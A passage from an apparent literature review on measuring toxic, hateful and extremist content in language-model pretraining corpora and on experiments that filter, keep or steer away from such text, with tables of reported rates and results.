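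*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) reports an average toxicity score of 15.7% across all documents in the same replica. This is higher than Gehman and colleagues' 2.1% because it averages scores instead of counting toxic documents, and even harmless documents usually score a little above zero. The most toxic 2% of documents average 65.8%, which fits well with Gehman and colleagues' count.

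For *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) sampled 1% of the files in Common Crawl's release of late 2020. They filtered the pages by language and ran three hate speech detectors on the 5.8 million that remained. HateSonar, a simple statistical classifier trained on tweets and forum posts, flagged 4.02% of the pages. DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media, flagged 5.24%, and a word list flagged 6.38%.

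The three detectors gave similar rates but flagged different kinds of content. The word list found racial slurs. HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories, while many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The word-list rate also depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Because word lists raise many false alarms, Luccioni and Viviano counted a page only if it contained at least three listed terms. The rate would have been 17.78% if they had required one term and 1.16% if they had required ten.

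One audit tested whether a common quality filter removes pornographic and hateful pages. The filter ranks pages by how well a model trained on good text, such as Wikipedia, can predict them. It worked for pornography, as pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 1.98% of the lowest-ranked third and only 0.08% of the highest. It was much less effective against hate speech, evidently because hateful pages can be well written. The hate speech detector HateSonar flagged 5.09% of pages in the lowest third and 3.47% in the highest, while another detector, DELIMIT, flagged 5.66% and 5.77%.

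### Pages that promote harm and pages that discuss it

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a larger and more recent audit, covers one million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are cleaned versions of Common Crawl. Mendu and colleagues object to labels that only distinguish safe from toxic, because they can put an article about suicide prevention in the same class as a page that encourages suicide. They use three labels instead. A "topical" page discusses a harmful subject neutrally, as news reports and textbooks do. A "toxic" page promotes the harm or helps people cause it. All other pages are "safe".

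OpenAI's GPT-4o applied these labels separately for five kinds of harm. The percentages in the table are shares of all pages in each corpus.

| Harm | Example of a topical page | Example of a toxic page | Toxic pages in Common Crawl | In C4 | In FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | A history of riots and protests | A page promoting hatred of an ethnic group | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
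| Ideological harm | An article on why some people believe the Earth is flat | Health disinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual content | Clinical advice on sexual health | Violent or exploitative pornography | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | An introduction to ethical hacking | A guide to buying drugs on the dark web | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | A recovery programme for addicts | A community that encourages anorexia | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
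| Any of the five | | | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The five categories add up to slightly more than the total because some pages belong to more than one. The paper's text gives toxic shares of 0.45% for C4 and 0.29% for FineWeb, but these can only refer to single categories, since the totals are 2.1% and 3.9%. The text also gives explicit pornography as 78% of the toxic content in Common Crawl. All sexual pages account for 2.2 of the 4.1 percentage points, or about 54%, so the 78% is presumably a share of the sexual pages alone.

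Most of what Mendu and colleagues call toxic is not rude or hateful language. The first row, where the rates are 0.2% to 0.3%, is the most relevant to insults, threats and slurs, but it leaves out ordinary rudeness, such as two strangers insulting each other under a video.

Topical pages are more common, at 3.4% of Common Crawl, 6.8% of C4 and 10.6% of FineWeb. The cleaned corpora have a higher share because quality filters remove many shopping pages, leaving proportionally more news, health and law. Removing shopping pages can raise the share of toxic pages in the same way. If 2 of 1,000 pages promote hatred and a filter removes 400 shopping pages, those two pages go from 0.2% of the total to 0.33%. This may be why hate and violence are no rarer in C4 and FineWeb than in the raw Common Crawl.

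Two experts classified 491 pages by hand to check GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o found 79% of the pages that the experts considered toxic, and the experts agreed with 87% of its toxic labels. For hate and violence, these figures were 61% and 73%. It had particular trouble with pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it. Mendu and colleagues chose the test pages to cover every kind of harm, so these error rates don't apply to a random sample, in which nearly all pages are harmless.

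Detection rates varied widely by model. With the same instructions, Google's Gemini 2 Flash detected 55% of the toxic test pages, Gemma 2 27B detected 23%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 detected 3%. The comparison is a little unfair because Mendu and colleagues had tuned the instructions for GPT-4o. Still, an auditor using the DeepSeek model would probably have reported almost no toxic text in web corpora.

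### Extremist speech in Dolma

Nikolaev and Mattheis measured this kind of variation by having four language models screen their 200,000 documents for extremism under three definitions. Gemma 4 flagged 195 documents using the British government's definition, while Llama 3.3 flagged 1,356 using one that centres on hostility between an in-group and an out-group. Llama was also inconsistent. When it had to flag documents that met any of the three definitions, it flagged 1,262, fewer than it had for one definition alone.

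A second model, GPT-4o mini, then rechecked every flagged document, which brought the counts much closer together, to between 150 and 286. Finally, Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, read 30 texts that both steps had flagged. Ten were extremist, nine of them right-wing, and two of those called openly for violence. Six more were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and one seemed designed to make extreme ideas look normal. The other 13 included four news articles about extremists or terrorists.

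From these results Nikolaev and Mattheis infer that Dolma probably contains hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech. They call this a lower bound because they had no good way to find extremist texts that the models had missed. That is reasonable for extremism and hate speech combined, but the counts for extremism alone could also be too high, because only a third of the texts Mattheis read qualified as extremist.

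### Old books and language for children

Developers who want to avoid copyright disputes can train on public-domain text, much of it from the 18th and 19th centuries. Arnett and colleagues audited one such collection, Common Corpus, by having Llama 3.1 rate 2 million samples in nine languages. The model scored each sample from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of bias (race or origin, gender, religion and disability). For each kind of bias, generally fewer than 5% of the samples scored above zero. Violence was more common, partly because Llama flagged almost any description of a violent event. The rates are rough because the researchers had only 15 hand-labelled texts to calibrate the model.

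Prejudice in old newspapers often appears in ordinary prose. One item described the social register of an Osage community as "considerably diluted with Indian blood", and human annotators gave it the highest score for racial bias. Classifiers trained on modern web text work poorly on such material. Arnett and colleagues tried one that gave a toxicity score of 0.99 to a Bible passage about permitted foods and tithes. It gave 0.97 to a text about the inscription on a French church bell, perhaps because of the capital letters and scanning errors.

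Text meant for children can also be toxic. BabyLM is a research competition whose participants train models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. Its standard corpus includes speech addressed to children, children's stories and film subtitles. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports that two classifiers run on the 2023 version flagged 3.12% of the sentences as toxic and 0.55% as hateful. Together they flagged 3.39%, so about half of the sentences flagged as hateful were not flagged as toxic.

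For comparison, Trhlik and colleagues reconstructed the training corpus of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and found that only 0.95% of its sentences were toxic and 0.34% hateful. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), written by the competition's organisers, describes the finding more broadly, as a comparison with the corpora of larger models such as BERT. But BERT's corpus was the only one tested, and it consists of Wikipedia articles and books, which are probably more polite than film dialogue. Subtitles account for over a fifth of the words in the 2026 version of BabyLM. There is no evidence that BabyLM is more toxic than the web corpora used to train current models.

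Models trained on the BabyLM corpus had already produced hate speech in conversations with a second model acting as their teacher. Gul and colleagues therefore released a detoxified version of the corpus for the 2026 competition, using the procedure of Trhlik and colleagues.

### Why the rates do not line up

| Corpus and audit | Sample | Instrument | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
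| GPT-2's corpus, Gehman and colleagues | About 8 million documents | Perspective, score of 0.5 or more | Toxic documents | 4.3% |
| Common Crawl, Luccioni and Viviano | 5.8 million pages | Two classifiers and a word list | Pages with hate speech | 4.0% to 6.4% |
| Common Crawl, Mendu and colleagues | 1 million pages | GPT-4o | Pages that promote hate or violence | 0.2% |
| Dolma, Nikolaev and Mattheis | 200,000 documents | Four language models, rechecked by a fifth | Extremist documents | 0.08% to 0.14% |
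| BabyLM, Trhlik and colleagues | About 100 million words | Detoxify | Toxic sentences | 3.1% |

The two audits of Common Crawl differ by a factor of at least 20 in their estimates of hateful content. Changes to the archive between the audits are unlikely to explain a gap that large. More likely, part of it arises because the older detectors flagged pages for their vocabulary, while GPT-4o was instructed to exclude pages that only report or discuss hatred. Adding the topical pages on hate and violence (1.2%) raises the newer figure to only 1.4%, so the rest of the gap probably comes from false alarms by the older detectors and hateful pages that GPT-4o missed.

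Human readers might consider many of the texts that filters flag harmless. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they judged.

Rates also depend on whether an audit counts sentences, pages or documents. If 1% of sentences are toxic and scattered at random, about 18% of 20-sentence pages will contain at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). Real toxic sentences cluster, which makes the gap smaller, but BabyLM's 3.1% of sentences still cannot be compared directly with GPT-2's 4.3% of documents. The safest comparisons are between corpora within one audit, such as C4 with Common Crawl or BabyLM with BERT's corpus.

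### From a rate to an effect

A small percentage can still be a lot of text. If 0.2% of a corpus of 22 trillion tokens promoted hatred or violence, that would be 44 billion tokens, several hundred times the size of the entire BabyLM corpus. Neither number is enough to predict how a model trained on the corpus would behave. Two corpora might have the same rate of toxic passages, but the passages could stand alone in one and come with replies that condemn them in the other. A model could plausibly learn different things from each.

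Separately from their audit, Mendu and colleagues gave six existing base models from Google, Meta and Mistral the openings of 10,376 passages from web pages, cut at the point where a toxic continuation seemed most likely. The result was toxic about 76% of the time when the opening was already toxic, compared with about 10% when it was safe. Because the researchers had not varied the models' training data, the test cannot show how much of the toxic output came from the kinds of page they had counted. They name training on filtered and unfiltered versions of the data as future work.

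All of these audits concern pretraining text. Nikolaev and Mattheis remark that researchers have given little attention to the composition of either pretraining or post-training data. An overall rate would probably be even less informative for fine-tuning data, since a very small dataset can change a model's persona, though a person can read a dataset that small in full.

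## Experiments that remove toxic text before pretraining

To measure the effect of toxic pages, which an audit can only count, researchers pretrain one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without its toxic pages, then compare the two. Three groups ran the first experiments of this kind, two in 2021 and one in 2023, with models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. In all three, the models trained on filtered text produced less toxic text. The filters also had drawbacks, and later work has confirmed some of these and cast doubt on others.

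### Keeping everything else the same

The two models should differ only in their training data. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of a recent filtering experiment, gives this as the reason such studies can support causal claims. In practice, the filtered corpus is usually also smaller. If a model does worse after 30% of its training documents are removed, the cause might be the loss of toxic text or the smaller amount of text overall.

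The first experiments trained every model for the same number of steps, but the models trained on filtered data saw fewer distinct documents. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the removed documents with clean ones. This makes the comparison fairer, but a developer already using all the available text has no clean documents to add.

Pretraining is also expensive, so researchers usually train only one model on each version of a corpus. Two models trained on the same corpus would differ slightly by chance, and these studies do not measure by how much. Small differences between models trained on different versions may therefore be due to chance.

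### Five thresholds and an inverse filter

Longpre and colleagues ran the largest of the early experiments, training 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They scored the documents in C4 for toxicity with Perspective and removed those above a threshold, which ranged from 0.95 to 0.3 across models. Their copy of C4 still contained the pages that the usual list of banned words normally removes, so they also trained a model with that list as the only filter. Another model had an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of documents, those that scored below 0.06.

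They fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on about 30 datasets. To measure toxic generation, they sampled 25 continuations per prompt from each model before fine-tuning. The last column of the table combines the toxicity probability on harmless prompts, the toxicity probability on toxic prompts, and the share of toxic continuations of prompts about gender, race and religion. The published figures match a simple average of the relative changes in these three measures.

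| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Question answering | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxic generation overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, below 0.06 removed | 92% | +1.7% | 49.6% | 87.8% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 41.8% | 84.6% | 0 |
| Above 0.95 removed | 98% | +0.2% | 41.9% | 84.3% | 0 |
| Above 0.9 removed | 95% | −0.7% | 40.3% | 81.1% | −9.0% |
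| Above 0.7 removed | 86% | −1.2% | 34.8% | 71.3% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 removed | 76% | −2.0% | 30.0% | 65.2% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 removed | 61% | −2.7% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −52.1% |
| Banned words removed | 79% | Not reported | 31.8% | 74.7% | −25.6% |

Toxic generation fell with almost every step towards a stricter filter, which is hard to explain as chance. The strictest filter halved it but removed 39% of the data. Perspective was more efficient than the word list. At a threshold of 0.7, it reduced toxic generation nearly as much while removing 14% of the data instead of 21%.

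The effect was weaker on the Pile, a corpus that combines 22 sources, including books, research papers and code. Removing text that scored above 0.3 cut about the same share of the data as it had from C4, but toxic generation fell by only 31%. Results on toxic prompts were also erratic, with a toxicity probability of 80% at a threshold of 0.9 but 83% at the stricter thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5.

Perspective both filtered the data and graded the output, so these reductions may be too large. An experiment by Coalson and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the choice of grader matters. They removed documents that Detoxify scored above 0.25 and trained a one-billion-parameter model on the rest. When Detoxify graded the output, the model's toxicity probability fell from 59% to 36%, a relative drop of 40%. When a classifier trained on ToxiGen graded the same continuations, it fell from 56%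 to 41%, a relative drop of 27%. The gap is partly because the second classifier is meant to detect politely worded stereotypes, which Detoxify was not built to find.

### Whether the filter or the missing data costs performance

The loss in question answering is small, at 1.2% for a threshold of 0.7 and 2.7% for 0.3. Longpre and colleagues warn that it may be due to having less training data overall. A model trained on C4 with the same amount of text removed at random would have shown whether this was the cause, but the study did not include one.

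Their other results suggest that the amount of data is only part of the explanation. The inverse filter removed 8% of C4, and question answering improved by 1.7%. A filter that removed 27% of C4 for low quality improved it by 1.2%, whereas removing 24% for toxicity made it 2.0% worse. The documents that Perspective flags seem to be more useful than average. In C4 they were 2.5 times as long as the average document and scored higher for quality than documents with low toxicity.

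Coalson and colleagues found that the toxicity filter lowered four models' accuracy at predicting the last word of a story passage by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, even though they had replaced the missing text. The models, which had up to about a billion parameters, became very slightly better at predicting ordinary web text.

*Dolma* (2024), which documents the open corpus of that name, found the opposite. Its developers trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on web text filtered for hateful and sexual content. A very strict threshold, which removed about a third of the text, generally gave better results on standard tests than a loose one, which removed 5.5 to 7.3%. The strict threshold was so low (0.0004) that the filter probably also removed a lot of ordinary junk, which would make it partly a quality filter. The developers still chose the loose threshold because they needed the tokens.

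### Quality filters and toxic output

Many developers filter web text for quality, usually with a classifier trained to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia and books. Longpre and colleagues tested a classifier that Google used for its PaLM model. Question answering improved by 0.7 to 2.5% at all four filtering thresholds, even when the filter removed more than half the data, but toxic generation rose by 7 to 11%.

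Removing low-quality pages can raise the share of toxic pages in what is left, because low-quality pages are often advertisements or repetitive text, which are rarely toxic. Removing shopping pages can have the same effect.

The inverse quality filter, which removes the best 27% of C4, also increased toxic generation, by 9.7%. If the explanation above were correct, it should have made models less toxic. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score cannot explain the behaviour. Toxic text may be concentrated in the middle of the quality scale, between advertisements at the low end and encyclopaedic prose at the high end, so removing either end would leave a more toxic remainder.

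The size of the increases is also less certain than it looks, because the paper reports two different sets of results for the model trained on unfiltered C4. On the prompts about gender, race and religion, 3.9% of its continuations are toxic in one table and 3.4% in the other. The comparison with quality filters uses the lower figure. With the other set of results as the baseline, the increases shrink from 7–11% to 3–6%. The direction is more certain, because all five quality-filtered models had a higher toxicity probability on harmless prompts, at 44–46% compared with 41.8%.

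Newer quality filters may behave differently. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that filters that select educational content are associated with lower toxicity. A classifier that selects textbook-like explanations would reject most erotic fiction, while one trained on books might well accept it.

### Leaving out whole sources

Longpre and colleagues also grouped the Pile's sources into nine categories and trained nine models, each on the Pile with one category removed. All changes in the table are relative to the model trained on the full Pile.

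| Category removed | Share of the Pile | Toxic generation | Recognising toxic text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 7% | −6.2% | −1.3% | −2.7% |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 7% | −5.2% | −1.5% | −1.4% |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −2.1% | −1.9% | −4.8% |
| Academic papers | 13% | −1.2% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −0.2% | −0.2% | −1.2% |
| Subtitles, chat logs and emails | 1% | +0.4% | +0.1% | +0.4% |
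| Code and mathematics | 19% | +0.6% | +0.2% | −0.1% |
| Legal texts | 9% | +0.8% | −0.4% | −0.6% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | +4.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% |

The three sources whose removal reduced toxic generation most were also the three that contributed most to question answering, so a developer who dropped them to make a model less toxic would also make it worse at answering questions. Removing academic papers, legal texts or code hardly changed toxic generation, and these small changes roughly indicate the noise in the measurements. The changes for books, OpenWeb and Wikipedia were clearly larger.

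About two-thirds of the improvement from removing books comes from the prompts about gender, race and religion, where the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.6% to 4.0%. The paper's margins of error for those two figures overlap. The OpenWeb result has a different weakness, because the RealToxicityPrompts sentences come from an earlier collection of pages linked from Reddit. The other models had therefore probably seen text very similar to the test prompts, and perhaps some of the original sentences with their toxic endings. The model trained without OpenWeb avoided at least some of this exposure, and its toxicity probability on harmless prompts was the lowest of the nine.

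### Stricter thresholds and human judges

Two years earlier, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind had trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 filtered with Perspective at much lower thresholds (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021). The last two columns of the table show cross-entropy loss on documents left out of training.

| Documents removed | C4 kept | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Loss on the least toxic text | Loss on the most toxic text |
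|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Most of the benefit on harmless prompts came from removing the first 15% of documents, which barely affected the model's ability to predict civil text. The last step removed another 35% of the corpus for a gain of three percentage points, but the resulting model predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

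Welbl and colleagues removed only 15% of C4 with a threshold of 0.2, while Longpre and colleagues removed 39% with a threshold of 0.3, which should have been more lenient. Welbl and colleagues started from the standard version of C4, which already excluded pages with banned words. That can explain much of the gap but probably not all of it, so the two groups may also have scored documents differently. Developers therefore can't simply copy a threshold from one of these papers.

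Unlike most such studies, Welbl and colleagues asked people to judge the output. At least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations per model. On average, people also found the filtered models less toxic, and their ratings broadly agreed with Perspective's. This is the best evidence from the early experiments that filtering reduces toxicity as people understand it, and not just the scores of the classifier used for filtering.

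Perspective and human raters agreed poorly at the top of the scale. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people considered a much smaller share toxic for the filtered models than for the unfiltered one. With the strongest measures, most of the flagged continuations were false alarms. Of the continuations from the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The remaining 17% on harmless prompts is therefore probably an overestimate, and pushing it lower might only teach the model to avoid certain topics.

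Welbl and colleagues also tested an alternative to pretraining filters that doesn't require retraining the model. They had the unfiltered model write up to four versions of each continuation and used a separate classifier to pick an acceptable one. This lowered the toxicity probability on harmless prompts to 5%, compared with 17% for the strictest pretraining filter. Combining the two methods lowered it to 1%.

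### Unequal losses

The filtered models became worse at predicting text about some groups of people, even when that text was harmless. Welbl and colleagues tested this with sentences from Wikipedia. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but it raised the loss for female actors more. Among the ethnic groups in the test, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it.

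Filtering also widened the gap in performance between dialects. African-American English makes up only 0.07% of the documents in C4, and the model trained on unfiltered text was already worse at predicting tweets in it than tweets in the English typical of white Americans (losses of 5.53 and 4.77). Perspective is more likely to rate African-American English as toxic, so a filter based on its scores removes a larger share of it.

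Automatic scores also suggested that the most heavily filtered model was more toxic when continuing African-American English, with a toxicity probability of 22% compared with 14% for the other dialect. Human raters, however, found 2% of the continuations toxic for African-American English and 4% for the other dialect, a gap well within the margin of error for 100 samples each.

A filter can introduce a large bias while barely changing the loss. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that reject a model's finished outputs. If such a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most −(1/n) × log ε. For example, a filter with an ε of 0.01 could reject 99% of texts about women. The system would then almost never write about women, but its loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.046 per token. Welbl and colleagues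 advise similar caution with pretraining filters.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) supports the finding of unequal effects. It applied existing filters to newer web pages, and the word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of sentences that mention Western women and 2.3% of those that mention Western men.

### Scoring a page by what it makes likely

Perspective and word lists both screen pages by their wording. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tried to detect the views behind the wording. They wrote four trigger phrases that sum up rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as "Social justice warriors hate the white race." They then used a language model to calculate how likely a trigger phrase was to follow the beginning of each document. A high probability suggests that the document expresses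 similar views.

The filter scores each document d by the maximum of log p(t | d) over a set of trigger phrases t, and removes documents that score above −4.0. In an invented example with the three-token phrase "[Group] ruin everything", the score is the average log probability per token.

| Document | Probability of each token | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rant about the group, without slurs | 0.05, 0.02, 0.2 | −2.84 | Removed |
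| A news report that quotes such rants | 0.03, 0.01, 0.15 | −3.34 | Removed |
| A bread recipe | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.05 | −6.37 | Kept |

The method can catch the polite rant, which a word list would miss. It also removes the news report, because the phrase is a plausible continuation there too. In practice, human evaluators labelled 9.4% of the documents proposed for removal as harmful, 5.9% as discussing or opposing hateful views, and 83% as harmless. They labelled 0.7% of the remaining documents as harmful. The pages removed for resembling "Antifa is anti-American." included a website's rules on keeping comments civil.

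The final filter, applied after a list of banned words, removed 3.7% of a 366-gigabyte corpus. If the evaluators' rates hold for that 3.7%, it caught only about a third of the harmful documents. Ngo and colleagues still found a benefit when they trained models with 355 million parameters. The maximum toxicity score was 0.93 for the unfiltered model, 0.88 with the word list alone, and 0.78 with the word list and all four phrases. With just the phrase about social justice warriors, it was 0.75. Filtering with three more phrases should not make a model more toxic, so differences of about 0.03 in this experiment are probably noise.

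The effects on performance are also odd. The word list alone lowered accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 68.0% to 62.2%, but adding the second filter raised it to 67.5%. It is hard to see how removing a further 3.7% of the text could reverse nearly all the loss. Ngo and colleagues suggest that filtered models do worse partly because the tests contain offensive text, but removing those examples in a follow-up experiment did not help the filtered model catch up.

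Developers can adapt this method to any views they can put into a sentence. This flexibility is useful, but Ngo and colleagues point out that someone could use it to remove political opposition from a corpus. The method also needs a fairly large model to score text, because models with 128 million and 355 million parameters did not reliably find relevant text.

### Removing facts and removing a tendency

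Filtering has produced more striking results with technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon. They used a list of about 6,000 terms to flag documents. The strong version of the filter dropped any document with at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the weaker version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents during the final stage of pretraining. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the removed subject when the questions had no answer choices, with little or no loss of general ability. They also scored below the unfiltered model after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the removed material. But they could use such information when it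 was in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues ask why this works for biology when filtering out toxic text does not seem to give lasting protection. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity requires no precise knowledge. A laboratory procedure depends on particular quantities and temperatures, which a model can hardly guess if it has never seen them. An insult needs only words like "you" and "stupid", which occur in novels, news reports and dictionaries, and no filter could remove them all.

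This explanation is plausible, but the two lines of research measure success differently. O'Brien and colleagues study deliberate attempts to break safeguards. Their evidence on toxicity comes mainly from attacks on models that other researchers had trained on filtered data and then fine-tuned for safety. Longpre and Welbl mostly measured toxicity in ordinary continuations, and by that standard filtering works rather well. Their main metric is also strict, because a prompt counts as producing toxic output if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic.

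In both cases, a prompt can supply what the filter removed. The biology models could answer questions about a passage included in the prompt, and a toxic prompt gives a model hostile language to continue. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter lowered the toxicity probability by 53% on harmless prompts but only 35% on toxic ones.

Filtering's effects on facts and on tendencies might differ more in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models across a hundredfold range of sizes and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. For the largest, filtering had the same effect as making training on medicine 7,000 times less efficient. Nobody has published a comparable study for toxicity. The only hint comes from the small models of Coalson and colleagues, in which filtering reduced the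 probability of toxic output by 46% at 160 million parameters, 42% at 410 million and 40% at one billion. All three models trained on the same billion tokens, far too few for the largest, so the trend may not continue. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) mentions anecdotal evidence that models trained with more computing power do better with looser filters, but this evidence concerns general performance, not toxicity.

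## Experiments that keep, label or rewrite toxic text

Filtering toxic text out of the training data makes a model's output less toxic, but it also removes useful text and, as Longpre and colleagues found, can make the model worse at recognising toxicity. Other researchers have therefore kept toxic text in the corpus in some form. Some leave it unchanged and rely on later training to suppress its effects, while others label it or have another model rewrite it.

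### The case for keeping it

Li and colleagues, who trained models on web text mixed with 4chan posts, point out that few people now use a base model without post-training. They therefore care less about how toxic the base model is than about how toxic it remains after developers have tried to reduce its toxicity. They cite evidence that post-training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output without erasing it. If the mechanism survives post-training, developers would at least want to locate it and suppress it precisely.

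One way to suppress toxic output is steering. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. A developer who has found the direction for toxicity can shift the activations away from it while the model writes. This avoids side effects only if the direction represents little besides toxicity. A model trained on hardly any toxic text might represent toxicity and slang, for example, with almost the same direction, and steering it away from insults would then also affect its use of slang.

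### Entanglement

Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. If each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, its entanglement is

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is 0 when a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 when it lies on the same line as another. Opposite directions also interfere, because steering away from one strengthens the other, so the formula uses the absolute value.

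A model that has more features than dimensions can't keep them all at right angles. For N unit directions in M dimensions, the squares of all N² dot products, including each direction with itself, add up to at least N²/M. The products of each direction with itself contribute N. The other N(N − 1) products therefore have an average square of at least (N − M)/((N − 1)M), and the largest in absolute value is at least the square root of this. With 12 features in 4 dimensions, the sum is at least 36, which leaves at least 24 for the other 132 products. Their average square is at least about 0.18, so at least one feature has an entanglement of about 0.43 or more. The true minimum is a little higher, because reaching this bound would require every pair of directions to meet at the same angle, which is impossible for 12 directions in four dimensions.

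Li and colleagues tested whether rare features end up more entangled in a tiny model with these dimensions. Its training data came from three artificial sources with four repeating sequences each, and each sequence counted as a feature. When one source supplied much less data than the others, its features were more entangled. As its share grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the average of the other features, about 0.8. This supports the argument, but a real language model has thousands of dimensions and an unknown number of features, so the toy model is weak evidence of how large the effect would be there.

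### Adding 4chan to a web corpus

The main experiment used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Li and colleagues kept about 20 billion tokens of C4 in every corpus and added 4chan posts, raising their share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained two models with different random seeds on each mixture, which few pretraining studies do.

Li and colleagues tested how clearly the models represented toxicity by training simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements. Each probe used the activations of one attention head, a small component of the model that passes information between tokens. On average, the probes were only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval) in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on C4 alone. Li and colleagues considered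 the heads with the most accurate probes more important than the average, because steering uses only those heads, and the 4chan model had more heads with very accurate probes.

They then steered the 30 selected heads at three strengths, and also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The table compares the C4 model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is the average Perspective score, from 0 to 100, over 3,000 prompts from each dataset. Loss is measured on ordinary web text.

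| Treatment | C4 only: ToxiGen | C4 only: RealToxicityPrompts | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
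| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the 4chan model is more toxic than the C4 model on both tests. With weak steering, it is much less toxic than the C4 model on ToxiGen (16.25 compared with 36.30), and the two models have nearly equal loss. Strong steering almost eliminates measured toxicity on ToxiGen but severely reduces the model's quality. Its loss rises from 2.62 to 3.23, which means it typically gives the correct next token only a little over half the probability it gave before.

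The advantage is less clear on RealToxicityPrompts. Steering at a given strength disturbs the 4chan model more than the C4 model, so it is fairer to compare settings with similar losses. The 4chan model with medium steering scores 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, which is practically the same as the C4 model with strong steering, at 13.33 and a loss of 2.88. The larger benefit on ToxiGen could be partly due to the probes, if the steering directions came from those trained on ToxiGen statements.

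The result for preference training may be more important, because developers already use this method routinely. It hardly changed the C4 model's score on ToxiGen, but it lowered the 4chan model's from 49.50 to 27.45, at a loss of only 2.73. The 4chan model also did better on RealToxicityPrompts, at 13.02 compared with 29.67. Supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, web questions and code also made the 4chan model much less toxic, but only slightly less toxic than the C4 model (37.62 compared with 39.27 on ToxiGen).

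Steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then more toxic as it rose further, although they stayed less toxic than the steered C4 model. General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%, accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan text and between 31.4% and 32.8% with it.

### Limits of the 4chan experiment

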